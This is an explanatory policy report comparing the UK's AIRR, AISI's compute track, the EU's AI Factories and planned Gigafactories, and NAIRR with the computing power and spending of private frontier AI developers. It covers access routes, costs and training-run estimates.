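The consultancy London Economics published the official evaluation of AIRR's early phase in November 2026. Salmon reports that the consultants called the speed and efficiency of the set-up "remarkable" and that universities were the heaviest users, accounting for 414 projects at 43 institutions. About two-fifths of users said AIRR had led to new innovations, products or services. These are the opinions of people who had received free computing, so they show that users were satisfied but don't show what AIRR achieved compared with other uses of the money. A companion report estimates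 that the UK's AI compute investments return £6 for every £1 of public spending, but this is a central estimate and not a measured result.

AIRR could meet demand during the period the consultants studied, but they saw signs of strain afterwards, particularly as the government's Sovereign AI fund allocated more computing time. Salmon reports that a separate study by the consultancy Technopolis put current British demand for AI computing at 33 to 40 billion GPU-hours a year, measured in Nvidia H100 chips, and forecast 1.1 trillion by 2031. He says it also found that national facilities meet around 15% of current demand.

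These two numbers are hard to reconcile. Fifteen percent of 33 billion is about 5 billion hours, roughly a hundred times what Isambard-AI could supply running continuously. The 15% may describe how survey respondents get their computing rather than a share of total hours. If so, it probably overstates the role of public machines, since Technopolis noted that existing users of national facilities were likely to be over-represented in the survey.

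### The tracks for AISI and Sovereign AI

AISI does not have to compete in any of these calls. In its July 2025 roadmap, DSIT planned general access for a wide range of users, larger awards for scientific missions, and dedicated tracks for AISI and a new Sovereign AI Unit. Ministers told the UK Parliament that the dedicated access was part of a new system guided by national priorities.

According to the roadmap, AISI will use its computing time to evaluate foundation models (large general-purpose AI models), attack models to find their weaknesses, and analyse risks from the most advanced systems. DSIT argued that AISI needs reliable computing in a secure environment to work "independently, flexibly, and at scale". AISI decides how to use its allocation, so its staff can test a newly released model without waiting for a UKRI decision or persuading a reviewer that the test will help the economy.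 They can also repeat old tests as often as they like.

The Sovereign AI Unit, set up inside DSIT, controls its own share in the same way but for a very different purpose. It has up to £500 million, in partnership with the state-owned British Business Bank, to build up the UK's AI industry. It gives computing time to companies and projects it sponsors, and Salmon describes it as a venture fund for start-ups. One of its early investments was £8 million for OpenBind, a consortium building a large open dataset for drug discovery.

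The unit began testing its compute offer before AIRR had fully opened. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity*, a pilot call that closed on 7 July 2025, sought ambitious projects that needed Isambard-AI. It favoured experienced teams, because applicants had to have used GPUs for frontier AI research and to show that they were held back by a lack of computing power rather than expertise.

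DSIT has placed the Sovereign AI Unit alongside AISI, although their interests can conflict. The roadmap lists partnerships with the AI companies Anthropic and Cohere among the Sovereign AI Unit's first projects, intended to give the UK a "stake" in frontier AI development. AISI has tested at least one of Anthropic's models. A government that wants an AI company to succeed in Britain may find it awkward if its own testers report serious problems with that company's products.

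The roadmap guarantees AISI access but does not give the size of its share, in GPU-hours or as a percentage. One percent of Isambard-AI's theoretical yearly capacity is about 480,000 GPU-hours, which is less than a large Open Access project can get, while ten percent would be 4.8 million. Because AISI shares the machines with start-ups and university scientists, a guarantee without a number is hard for outsiders to check, especially as demand grows. AISI decides how to use its hours, so it could in principle share some with evaluators outside government, but every use DSIT listed is AISI's own work.

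## What do the EU's AI Factories and planned AI Gigafactories provide?

Companies and researchers across Europe can apply for free time on EU-funded supercomputers through the AI Factories. The AI Gigafactories do not exist yet, but the EU wants each one to eventually be at least three times the size of its biggest current machine. Private consortia will build and run them, and governments will buy some of the computing time. EuroHPC manages both programmes. Neither programme gives safety testers a guaranteed share like the one the UK promised AISI.

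### How the EU and its member states split the cost

EuroHPC has existed since 2018 and is based in Luxembourg. The European Commission, 38 participating states and three private members sit on its board. EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), a set of slides for interested companies, lists EuroHPC's EU funding as €2.1 billion from the Digital Europe Programme, €1.7 billion from the research programme Horizon Europe and €300 million from the Connecting Europe Facility, which pays for infrastructure, for a total of €4.1 billion. National governments match the EU's contributions.

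The EU and participating countries pay for a supercomputer together, so both get time on it. EuroHPC allocates the EU's share through Europe-wide calls, and the countries allocate the rest under their own rules. A Finnish university, for example, can ask either EuroHPC or its national computing centre for time on LUMI, a supercomputer in northern Finland.

The Europe-wide calls are also open to some countries outside the EU. For machines acquired before 2020, EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* list the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine among the eligible countries. For newer machines, EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* ties eligibility to the Digital Europe Programme and Horizon Europe, which non-EU countries can join as associates. A British evaluator who fails to get time on AIRR may therefore be able to apply for time on a EuroHPC machine.

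### What a factory adds to a supercomputer

AI Factories' support for newcomers includes technical staff, training courses and data. HammerHAI in Stuttgart, which opened in April 2025, began providing such support before its own supercomputer was installed. According to BeBeez, it offers small amounts of computing for trials, language models that users can query, courses, and guidance on AI ethics and risk management. The supercomputer was due to arrive in the second quarter of 2026 and start work in the second half of the year.

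Factories are also setting up Data Labs, which help AI developers find, clean and combine datasets in fields such as healthcare, manufacturing and cybersecurity. Before a start-up could train a model on a hospital's scans, for example, someone would have to remove the patients' details and confirm that the law allows it. A Data Lab is supposed to remove the details and advise on the law.

EuroHPC JU counts 19 AI Factories in 16 countries, with an investment of €2.6 billion. It also counts 13 AI Factory Antennas, which are smaller national centres that connect local users to the supercomputer of a factory elsewhere.

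Far fewer than 19 factories have a new AI supercomputer in service. In January 2026 ten of them were still waiting for one, and the others relied on machines that EuroHPC already ran or had ordered. HammerHAI's was to be the first AI-optimised supercomputer deployed under the scheme. Some others are further behind, according to the decisions listed in EuroHPC JU's *Documents*. EuroHPC published its choice of supplier for LUMI-AI, the Finnish factory's new machine, in August 2026. In November it published the approval to start looking for a supplier for PIAST, a factory in Poznań, Poland.

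The largest machine, JUPITER, is at Jülich in Germany. It has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI, which uses the same type. The next largest are Leonardo in Italy, with nearly 14,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs, and LUMI, with nearly 12,000 AMD MI250X GPUs. MareNostrum 5 in Spain has only about 4,500 GPUs, but they are Nvidia H100s, which are newer and faster than Leonardo's A100s. EuroHPC has also bought Alice Recoque, in France. It and JUPITER are among Europe's first exascale systems (rated at one exaFLOP or more in high-precision arithmetic).

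### Who can use the machines

EuroHPC has three free access routes for industry and one, also free, for science, the public sector and EU-funded projects. The sizes in the table come mostly from *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025), a presentation for users. The waiting times apply only if EuroHPC meets its targets.

| Route | Open to | Size of award | Time to use it | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
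| Playground | Small firms, start-ups and new industrial users | 5,000 GPU-hours | 1 to 3 months | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Small firms and start-ups that know supercomputers | 10,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours | 1 to 3 months | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | Industry | 50,000 to 2.4 million GPU-hours | 3, 6 or 12 months | About 2 to 4 weeks |
| AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects | Researchers, public bodies, and companies in EU-funded projects | 20,000 to 90,000 node-hours | 6 months | About 1 to 3 months |

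A Playground award provides enough computing time to run two GPUs continuously for three months, and the largest Fast Lane award provides enough to run about 23 for the same period. Both are awarded without a competition. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) describes a short application, which staff check for eligibility and technical fit in order of arrival. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* describes a similar first-come, first-served process, with expert support from the factory.

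The Large Scale route is for AI models and applications that need over 50,000 GPU-hours, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* page. Access is competitive, with two deadlines a month and about two weeks of review after each. The largest award is enough to run about 270 GPUs for a year, more than the UK's AI Open Access route offers.

EuroHPC allocates time on the science route in node-hours. Most of the machines have four GPUs in each node, so an award comes to roughly 80,000 to 360,000 GPU-hours. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) set six deadlines for 2026, about two months apart, with access promised within a month of each. Experts score proposals on excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation. EuroHPC warns that high demand may leave parts of some machines unavailable. Proposals to its science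 calls that aren't specific to AI take four to six months to review.

A start-up that sells AI testing could get 50,000 GPU-hours within a week if it has used a supercomputer before. A university team that wanted to run the same tests and publish everything would have to wait one to three months, because the industrial routes accept only applicants from industry. Non-profit testing organisations don't clearly fit either category, though some would probably qualify as research institutes.

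The content of the work is less of an obstacle. The science route focuses on "ethical" AI and on foundation models, including large language models, so a study of how an open-weight model behaves should fit. Repeating somebody else's tests might still score poorly on innovation, as it might in Britain. After the project, the team must submit a report, acknowledge EuroHPC in its publications and help with events that publicise results, but none of this gives EuroHPC a veto over findings.

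EuroHPC gives some groups special treatment. Industrial innovation projects can take up to 30% of its share of machine time, and winners of certain awards from the European Innovation Council, the EU's fund for start-ups, skip the evaluation and get priority. EuroHPC also holds competitions for very large allocations, such as the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, whose winner gets up to 2.5% of all EuroHPC computing capacity for a year, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). On JUPITER alone, 2.5% would be 600 chips, or about 5 million GPU-hours over the year.

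The published calls have no equivalent for the AI Office or for evaluators. Public authorities can apply, but they compete with scientists. In October 2026 EuroHPC published a decision endorsing Destination Earth, an EU project that simulates the planet's climate and weather, for machine time in 2027 and 2028. The EU could presumably do the same for a model-testing programme.

### What "trustworthiness and compliance" means

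In April 2026 EuroHPC launched a call to make the factories and antennas work together more closely, with an indicative budget of €25 million, of which the EU would pay up to €12.5 million. EuroHPC JU (2026) said the initiative would "promote trustworthiness and compliance", which could be read to mean that the factories will check whether AI models are safe.

In the full text of the call, EuroHPC JU's *Cooperation of Artificial Intelligence Factories and Factories Antennas*, compliance mainly means that the factories follow common governance rules and that their users handle data lawfully. The winning team is supposed to develop ways to anonymise datasets, provide secure places to process them, and advise on what the law allows. It must also build a collection of web data that covers every EU language and complies with EU rules. The call describes trustworthy AI as something that start-ups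 and small firms will build with the factories' help.

The budget has the same emphasis. Of the EU's €12.5 million, the call suggests €7.5 million for connecting the Data Labs, €2.5 million for web data and €2.5 million for general coordination. The call mentions testing and validation only as things developers do to their own models with data from the labs. The tasks in the call do not include testing models for dangerous capabilities or helping outsiders check a developer's claims.

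Evaluators could still benefit from the lawful, well-documented data that these labs are supposed to supply. A tester needs such data, for example, to check whether a medical model works equally well for different groups of patients. The project will also choose common measures of the factories' impact, which could include support for independent testing, although the call doesn't ask for it.

EuroHPC received only three proposals. It ruled two inadmissible and selected the third for funding, with a score between 10 and 13 out of 15.

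### The gigafactory tender

The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), adopted in January, amended EuroHPC's founding law to provide for the gigafactories. On 30 July EuroHPC invited consortia of companies, investors and public bodies to bid to build and operate up to seven sites. In *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), EuroHPC JU says it expects public spending to attract more than €20 billion of private investment.

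The three larger gigafactories must reach 100,000 advanced chips, but only after a second phase of building. The four smaller ones need only 75,000. Politicians and journalists have often used the 100,000 figure to describe gigafactories in general. EuroHPC counts chips in H100 equivalents, so a site with chips faster than the H100 needs fewer of them. The figures below come from EuroHPC's preliminary June slides and from the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, which described the final call.

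| | Lot 1 | Lot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Minimum chips at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per project, opening phase | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money per project, expansion | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

If all seven projects get the maximum, the EU will spend €5 billion. Member states must at least match this, which gives the EU's figure of up to €10 billion in public money. The seven sites would have at least 220,000 chips when they opened and 600,000 after expansion.

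Most of the money is still uncertain. Only about €1 billion, the EU's share of the opening phase, was committed at the launch (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*). The other €4 billion depends on the EU budget that starts in 2028, which member states still have to agree. EuroHPC could therefore end up with seven sites that open at a third or two-fifths of their planned size and have no public money to expand.

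The national money has also caused delays. Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. On 5 November, EuroHPC JU updated its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) and moved the Lot 1 deadline to 4 February 2027, so that all member states could finish their budget procedures and submit their financial commitments. Lot 2 bidders still had until 3 December. Everyone who had already started or submitted a bid had to redo it through a new link.

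EuroHPC planned to select the winners in early 2027. Its June timetable allows about seven weeks for evaluation and a few more for signing contracts, so the Lot 1 winners could sign in spring 2027. EuroHPC expects sites to open within 18 months, which would give those winners until autumn 2028. Expansion could take up to another year once the money is available.

### What governments get for the money

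The January regulation let governments either help pay for the equipment upfront or promise to buy computing time of equivalent value once a site was running. Before the call, EuroHPC JU had planned to let each consortium choose either option. The tender allows only the purchase of computing time, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), a detailed reading of the tender specifications by a digital policy think tank.

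The EU and national governments will therefore be customers of the gigafactories. The EU's purchases can be worth at most 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and the member states together must contribute at least as much as the EU. In the June slides, EuroHPC put the total public contribution at up to a third of that cost. Operators bill every quarter for computing time they have already delivered. The tender calls governments an "anchor customer", a large buyer whose guaranteed payments help the operator persuade banks and investors to fund the rest.

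How many GPU-hours this buys depends on the prices in the winning bids. At €3 per GPU-hour, €10 billion would pay for about 3.3 billion GPU-hours. Spread over five years, that is 667 million a year, about 14 times what Isambard-AI could supply running continuously. This is nearly 13% of the seven sites' minimum capacity after expansion, or 19% at €2 per GPU-hour. The €2 billion from the EU and member states for the opening phase would buy about 133 million GPU-hours a year at €3.

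EuroHPC's framework contract lets the buyers allocate their hours to users or resell them. Member states decide how to use the time they pay for. A government could set aside part of its share for a national AI testing body, and the EU could do the same for the AI Office, without any change to the tender. Reserving 1% would provide nearly 7 million GPU-hours a year at the €3 price, almost three times the largest Large Scale award.

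No such reservation appears in EuroHPC's call page, launch announcement or slides for bidders, and Open Future mentions none in the tender specifications. The public share belongs to the EU and the participating governments as a whole. The European Commission's *AI Gigafactories* lists the public sector among the intended users, along with innovators, researchers and industry. EuroHPC's announcement particularly emphasises start-ups, growing companies and small firms.

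The European AI Forum, which represents over 3,000 AI companies, asked EuroHPC's board for AI Gigafactory capacity reserved for European users, with priority for start-ups, small firms and research institutions. Its letter, *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), did not mention evaluators or regulators.

Some features of the planned sites would suit evaluators. According to EuroHPC's slides, the sites must have extra security for critical applications and may host sensitive work, including work with both civilian and military uses. Evaluators testing whether a model can help design a weapon need this protection. The slides also list compliance audits among the optional services an operator could sell, but an audit that a customer buys from its computing supplier would probably not meet Adan and colleagues' standard of independence.

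A supervisory body will monitor each project, with one representative from the Commission and one from each national authority that buys computing time. It must approve any major change in ownership or purpose. Users from outside the EU who raise security concerns will also need its approval to get access. These powers do not give testers any right to use the machines.

The United States will also have some influence over how European sites are used, even if each site's European coordinator and EU law govern it day to day. Most of the advanced chips are American, and consortia that buy them must comply with any US restrictions on their use. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies.

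### Will anyone use the gigafactories?

Critics have asked since 2025 who needs so much computing in Europe. Agata Hidalgo of the start-up association France Digitale asked where the demand would come from and suggested that the EU should have worked out the need first, according to Science|Business' *EU’s AI gigafactories need rethink, says industry*. In May 2026 the Green MEP Sergey Lagodinsky complained that nobody could explain the business plan to him, according to Statement's *EU’s €20bn AI Gigafactory Plan Faces Doubts* (2026). Techzine's *EU’s €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash* reported that the Commission had by then delayed the call twice.

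The think tank interface, which has developed this argument furthest, says the Commission seems to treat a shortage of computing as the main reason Europe has fallen behind in AI, and so overlooks whether there are enough customers. It thinks a site could work if it secured one or a few customers with huge needs, as American sites do, or if it served many smaller ones.

Neither group of customers is certain to use the facilities. For a later policy brief, interface interviewed start-ups that build AI products for healthcare, defence and other regulated fields. It found demand for public computing, but the factories' services met only part of it. These start-ups weren't building frontier models, and companies that do, such as the French developer Mistral, often arrange their own private machines.

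The European Commission's main evidence of demand is the response to its 2025 request for expressions of interest. It received 76 replies from organisations that wanted to run gigafactories, some of them hoping for public money, and together they expected to buy at least three million GPUs. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, called the response overwhelming. The replies show that many companies would like to build the sites, but not that anyone would pay to use them.

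The tender deals with the problem more directly by requiring bidders to show evidence of customers, such as letters of intent or signed contracts. Large foreign cloud companies can count as customers. They may run their own services on the capacity they rent, and these may be exempt from some of the European control requirements that apply to the rest of the site. The operator must then present a plan, with dates, for attracting a wider range of European customers.

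The EU wants the gigafactories to reduce its reliance on American technology companies, but Open Future argues that those companies may be the only customers big enough to make the sites profitable. It cites the Commission's estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google will account for about 65% of demand for data centres in Europe by 2028. Open Future also objects that building large sites ahead of demand pushes European AI towards the kind of work that needs them. The European AI Forum had warned in March that the EU could spend billions on deepening its dependence on American companies.

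The Commission can reply that demand often follows supply. A start-up that can't get 5,000 chips doesn't write a business plan that needs them, so surveys of present use will understate what people would do with more. This is a fair point, but it is at least as good a reason to build one or two sites and see what happens as it is to build seven. The two-phase design partly allows this, since governments can judge the first phase before they pay for expansion.

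Weak demand could help model evaluators. Governments will have promised to buy hours whether or not they have enough users, and giving the unused hours to evaluators would cost little. If the gigafactories are full, evaluators will have to compete with companies that bring jobs and tax revenue, unless the EU or a member state has already reserved time for them.

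## How do public machines and budgets compare with frontier AI training?

A team with sole use of Isambard-AI for 90 days could do about three-quarters of the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Matching the computation used for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), would take the team more than eight years. JUPITER, the largest machine in the EU's programme, would need about two years to match Grok 4. A gigafactory could do it in under six months once it reached full size, but the largest private site already has about 11 times the minimum computing power required of a full-size gigafactory.

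### What 21 AI exaFLOPS means

The British government put AIRR's capacity at 21 AI exaFLOPS in 2025, nearly all of it from Isambard-AI. The design paper *Isambard-AI*, by McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods of the Bristol team, gives 21 exaFLOPS as the machine's speed in 8-bit arithmetic. This figure is generous even for 8-bit work. NVIDIA's data sheet for the GH200 chip lists peak speeds that vary with precision and with sparsity, a technique for skipping multiplications by zero. The ratings with sparsity are twice as high because they assume that half of the multiplications can be skipped.

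| Type of arithmetic | One GH200 chip (trillion operations a second) | All 5,448 chips (exaFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 3,958 | 21.6 |
| 8-bit, without sparsity | 1,979 | 10.8 |
| 16-bit, with sparsity | 1,979 | 10.8 |
| 16-bit, without sparsity | 990 | 5.4 |

Only the top row reaches the official 21 exaFLOPS. Developers usually train language models with few weights that are exactly zero, so skipping zeros rarely speeds up training, and 16-bit arithmetic is the safer assumption. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) use the 16-bit rating without sparsity unless a developer says it trained in 8-bit, in which case they assume the chip runs only about 1.5 times as fast. Isambard-AI's peak for training is therefore about 5.4 exaFLOPS, a quarter of the official figure.

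The unit also makes machines hard to compare with each other. JUPITER's one exaFLOP is a 64-bit rating, while Isambard-AI's 21 exaFLOPs is a rating for lower-precision arithmetic. In 64-bit arithmetic, Isambard-AI reaches about a quarter of an exaFLOP, and JUPITER has over four times as many of the same chips.

A better common unit is the H100-equivalent, the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 GPU. Each GH200 contains an H100, so it counts as one H100-equivalent. Isambard-AI has 5,448 and JUPITER about 24,000. The UK's target of 420 AI exaFLOPS by 2030 comes to about 106,000, if the government rates its future machines the same way as Isambard-AI.

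### How long would a public machine take?

For all of Isambard-AI over 90 days, at 35% utilisation (the share of its peak speed that a run achieves), the size of the training run would be:

5,448 chips × 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP a second × 0.35 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP

Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). A run of that size would take Isambard-AI about four months. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks the computing used for AI, estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 25 times as much as GPT-4. At the same rate, that would take Isambard-AI 8.4 years.

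Utilisation is the least certain number in this calculation. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for ordinary training on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. They assume much less for reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and the developer rewards good answers, because the chips spend much of that time generating answers. The table shows how much utilisation affects the result for Isambard-AI.

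| Utilisation | FLOP in 90 days | Time for a GPT-4-size run | Time for a Grok 4-size run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.6 × 10^25 | 286 days | 20 years |
| 25% | 1.0 × 10^25 | 172 days | 12 years |
| 35% | 1.5 × 10^25 | 123 days | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 2.1 × 10^25 | 86 days | 5.9 years |

A second calculation doesn't require a guess about utilisation. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train Grok 4, which would take Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips 5.2 years. This is shorter than 8.4 years because doing 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 246 million hours requires about 57% of the H100's 16-bit peak. Either xAI used its chips very efficiently, or it did some of the work in 8-bit, or one of the two estimates is wrong. Epoch AI says that both rest largely on public statements from xAI that are often vague. Five to eight years is a reasonable range for Isambard-AI, though a university team using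 an unfamiliar machine could easily take longer.

Isambard-AI might not last that long, since McIntosh-Smith and colleagues expect five to six years of service. At 80% use over five and a half years, it would deliver about 210 million GPU-hours, less than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 alone.

No sensible developer would start an eight-year run, because chips and training methods improve so quickly that a rival could wait a few years, buy better hardware and finish first. Epoch AI has used similar reasoning, with trends in hardware prices, algorithms and budgets, to estimate how long a run can usefully last. The years in these tables therefore measure size and don't describe a feasible project.

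The next table applies the same method to the other public machines, at 35% utilisation, with the largest private site for comparison. The gigafactories and the AIRR target are plans.

| Machine | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days | Time for a Grok 4-size run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 8.4 years |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 6.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 years |
| Smaller gigafactory at opening | 25,000 | 6.7 × 10^25 | 1.8 years |
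| Larger gigafactory at opening | 40,000 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 14 months |
| Larger gigafactory after expansion | 100,000 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 5.5 months |
| All of AIRR at its 2030 target | 106,000 | 2.9 × 10^26 | 5 months |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1.1 million | 3.0 × 10^27 | 15 days |

JUPITER is big enough to train a model that was commercially important less than two years ago. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, took about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which JUPITER could do in about seven weeks. Epoch AI based this estimate on Anthropic's comments that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars. It thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take JUPITER between two weeks and nearly five months.

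The bottom half of the table overstates usable public capacity. The UK plans to spread its 2030 capacity over several machines and rented cloud services, so a single run could not easily use all of it. At an expanded gigafactory with 100,000 chips, public money could buy 13% of the time at €3 per GPU-hour. That is equivalent to 13,000 chips running full-time, or about half of JUPITER.

### What one team can get

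These machines serve hundreds of projects at once, and no programme gives one team a whole machine for months. The largest award on the UK's Open Access route, 1.4 million GPU-hours, is about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP on Isambard-AI at 35% utilisation, less than a tenth of GPT-4's training compute. The largest EuroHPC award on the Large Scale route, 2.4 million GPU-hours, is about 1% of the GPU-hours that Epoch AI estimates were used to train Grok 4. The winner of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge gets 2.5% of JUPITER for a year, which would provide about a third of GPT-4's training compute.

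NAIRR is even smaller by this measure. At $3 per GPU-hour, the largest company pledges to the pilot would buy about 16 million GPU-hours, around 6.5% of those used to train Grok 4, for some 900 teams and teachers. The federal task force's 2023 plan set NAIRR's first goal at 192 to 240 million GPU-hours. Two years later, xAI apparently used slightly more than that on Grok 4 alone, probably on better chips.

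A team can do useful work, such as testing a finished model, with less than a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-4. But a university group can't use these awards to study how a frontier model behaves at different stages of training, or how it would change if retrained from scratch on different data. Only the companies can run these experiments at full scale.

### The largest private sites

Electrical power is another measure of the gap, and outsiders can estimate it from permits, company statements and satellite pictures of cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put the site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) for computing equipment. Colossus 2, which was first in September, was second at about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was third at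 about 824 MW. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

Isambard-AI uses less than 5 MW. The University of Bristol first proposed 3,000 GPUs, according to McIntosh-Smith and colleagues, and the government then asked for the largest system that would fit within the 5 MW the university had available. New Carlisle has over 200 times as much power. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, enough to run Isambard-AI at its 5 MW limit for about seven years.

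Power is only a rough guide to computing capacity, because some chips do much more computing per watt than others. New Carlisle leads on power, but in November 2026 Epoch AI still called Colossus 2 the world's largest AI data centre by computing capacity. In mid-2026 Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would have about 1.1 million H100-equivalents by July. Later figures imply nearly 1.2 million, because Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, and its *AI data centers updates* puts Horinger at 81,000 H100-equivalents.

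Colossus 2 therefore has about 200 times the computing power of Isambard-AI and 46 times that of JUPITER. It could do in under 11 hours what Isambard-AI does in 90 days. The seven gigafactories together would have about a fifth of Colossus 2's capacity when they open and just over half after they expand.

Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. The estimates measure how much power a site can draw, which may be more than it uses. Epoch AI also warns that companies split sites among many jobs and customers, so a training run may get only part of one. These caveats matter little when the gap is 46-fold or 200-fold.

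A single site also understates the computing power available to a developer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing power that five leading developers used at the end of 2025, whether they owned or rented it.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
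| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The five companies together have about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Isambard-AI and JUPITER combined equal about 0.5% of that. Companies also use their chips to answer customers' questions, so some of the difference is unrelated to training. OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research and customers in 2025, so about 870,000 H100-equivalents is a fairer figure for its research computing.

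OpenAI's total grew roughly 17-fold in two years, from about 103,000 at the end of 2023. By Narayan's count, Isambard-AI and Dawn gained no chips in AIRR's first nine months. Public programmes tend to keep a machine for five years or more, so they fall further behind until they buy the next one.

### What the money buys

Comparisons of public and private AI spending often mix up three figures. The cost of a cluster is the one-time cost of building the site and filling it with chips. Yearly spending is what a developer pays for all its computing in a year, mostly as rent if it owns few chips. The cost of a training run is the cost of the chip time used to train one model.

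Isambard-AI cost over £200 million to build, including the data centre. A 90-day training run on the whole machine would use about 11.8 million GPU-hours, worth about $24 million at $2 each. A run at that price is possible only if someone has already paid for the machine.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million. It calculated this in two ways, by multiplying 246 million H100-hours by a rental price of roughly $2, and by adding the cost of electricity to the value the chips lost during the run. The agreement between the two results supports the price assumptions but doesn't test the number of hours, which both methods use. If xAI's chips had run at 35% of their peak instead of 57%, the same training computation would have taken about 400 million hours and cost around $800 million.

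The table compares public and private money. It converts currencies at $1.30 to the pound and $1.15 to the euro, which are round rates for comparison only.

| Item | Spending per year | One-off cost |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR Operations Center, average over five years | $7 million | |
| NAIRR as the task force planned it in 2023 (never funded) | $430 million | |
| Isambard-AI, machine and building | | Over $260 million |
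| Isambard-AI, with running costs, over its service life | About $70 million | |
| AIRR expansion, expected in 2029 | Over $390 million | |
| Edinburgh supercomputer | | Up to $975 million |
| Public purchases from seven gigafactories, if spread over five years | Up to $2.3 billion | |
| MiniMax, research computing, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | |
| Z.ai, research computing, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | |
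| OpenAI, research computing, 2024 | $5 billion | |
| OpenAI, all computing, 2026 | About $50 billion | |
| Largest cloud companies, new computing infrastructure, 2025 | Over $300 billion | |
| Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site | | About $35 billion |
| Grok 4, final training run | | $490 million |

The $300 billion figure comes from DSIT, which cited it to explain why the UK needed to act. It measures capital spending on equipment that will last for years and serve many customers, so it isn't directly comparable with the $50 billion OpenAI has committed to spend on computing in 2026 alone. Adding the two would also count some chips twice, because the cloud companies buy chips and rent them to OpenAI.

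The public budgets are very small compared with OpenAI's yearly spending. At $50 billion a year, OpenAI will spend as much in three days as the UK expects to invest in AIRR in all of 2029. The maximum public contribution to the gigafactories, which may take five years or more to spend, equals about 12 weeks of OpenAI's spending.

Governments do not seem to be overpaying, however. Spread over its expected life at 80% use, Isambard-AI costs about £1.40 (roughly $1.90) per GPU-hour, which is at the bottom of Epoch AI's range of market rents for an H100. Public and private building costs are also similar. Isambard-AI cost about $48,000 per chip, while New Carlisle costs about $50,000 per H100-equivalent, based on Epoch AI's figures of $35 billion for roughly 700,000 of them. The EU's plan implies about $57,000, if EuroHPC JU gets the €20 billion of private investment it expects on top of €10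 billion of public money. Europe's seven gigafactories would then cost about as much in total as New Carlisle and have slightly less computing power. The British target looks less secure, because its budget of about £10,000 per H100-equivalent relies on prices falling steeply by 2030.

### Could a government pay for a frontier model?

Some public budgets could pay for a final training run on the scale of Grok 4's. The money the UK has set aside for AIRR's expansion could rent enough chips for two such runs. The planned public purchases from the gigafactories, about 667 million GPU-hours a year at €3 each, would cover nearly three a year.

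However, the final run accounts for less than half of the cost of developing a model. Before it starts, a developer runs experiments at different sizes, generates training data with existing models and trains versions that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. Nobody outside xAI knows whether the same ratio applied to Grok 4, but if it did, the computing behind that model would have cost roughly $5 billion.

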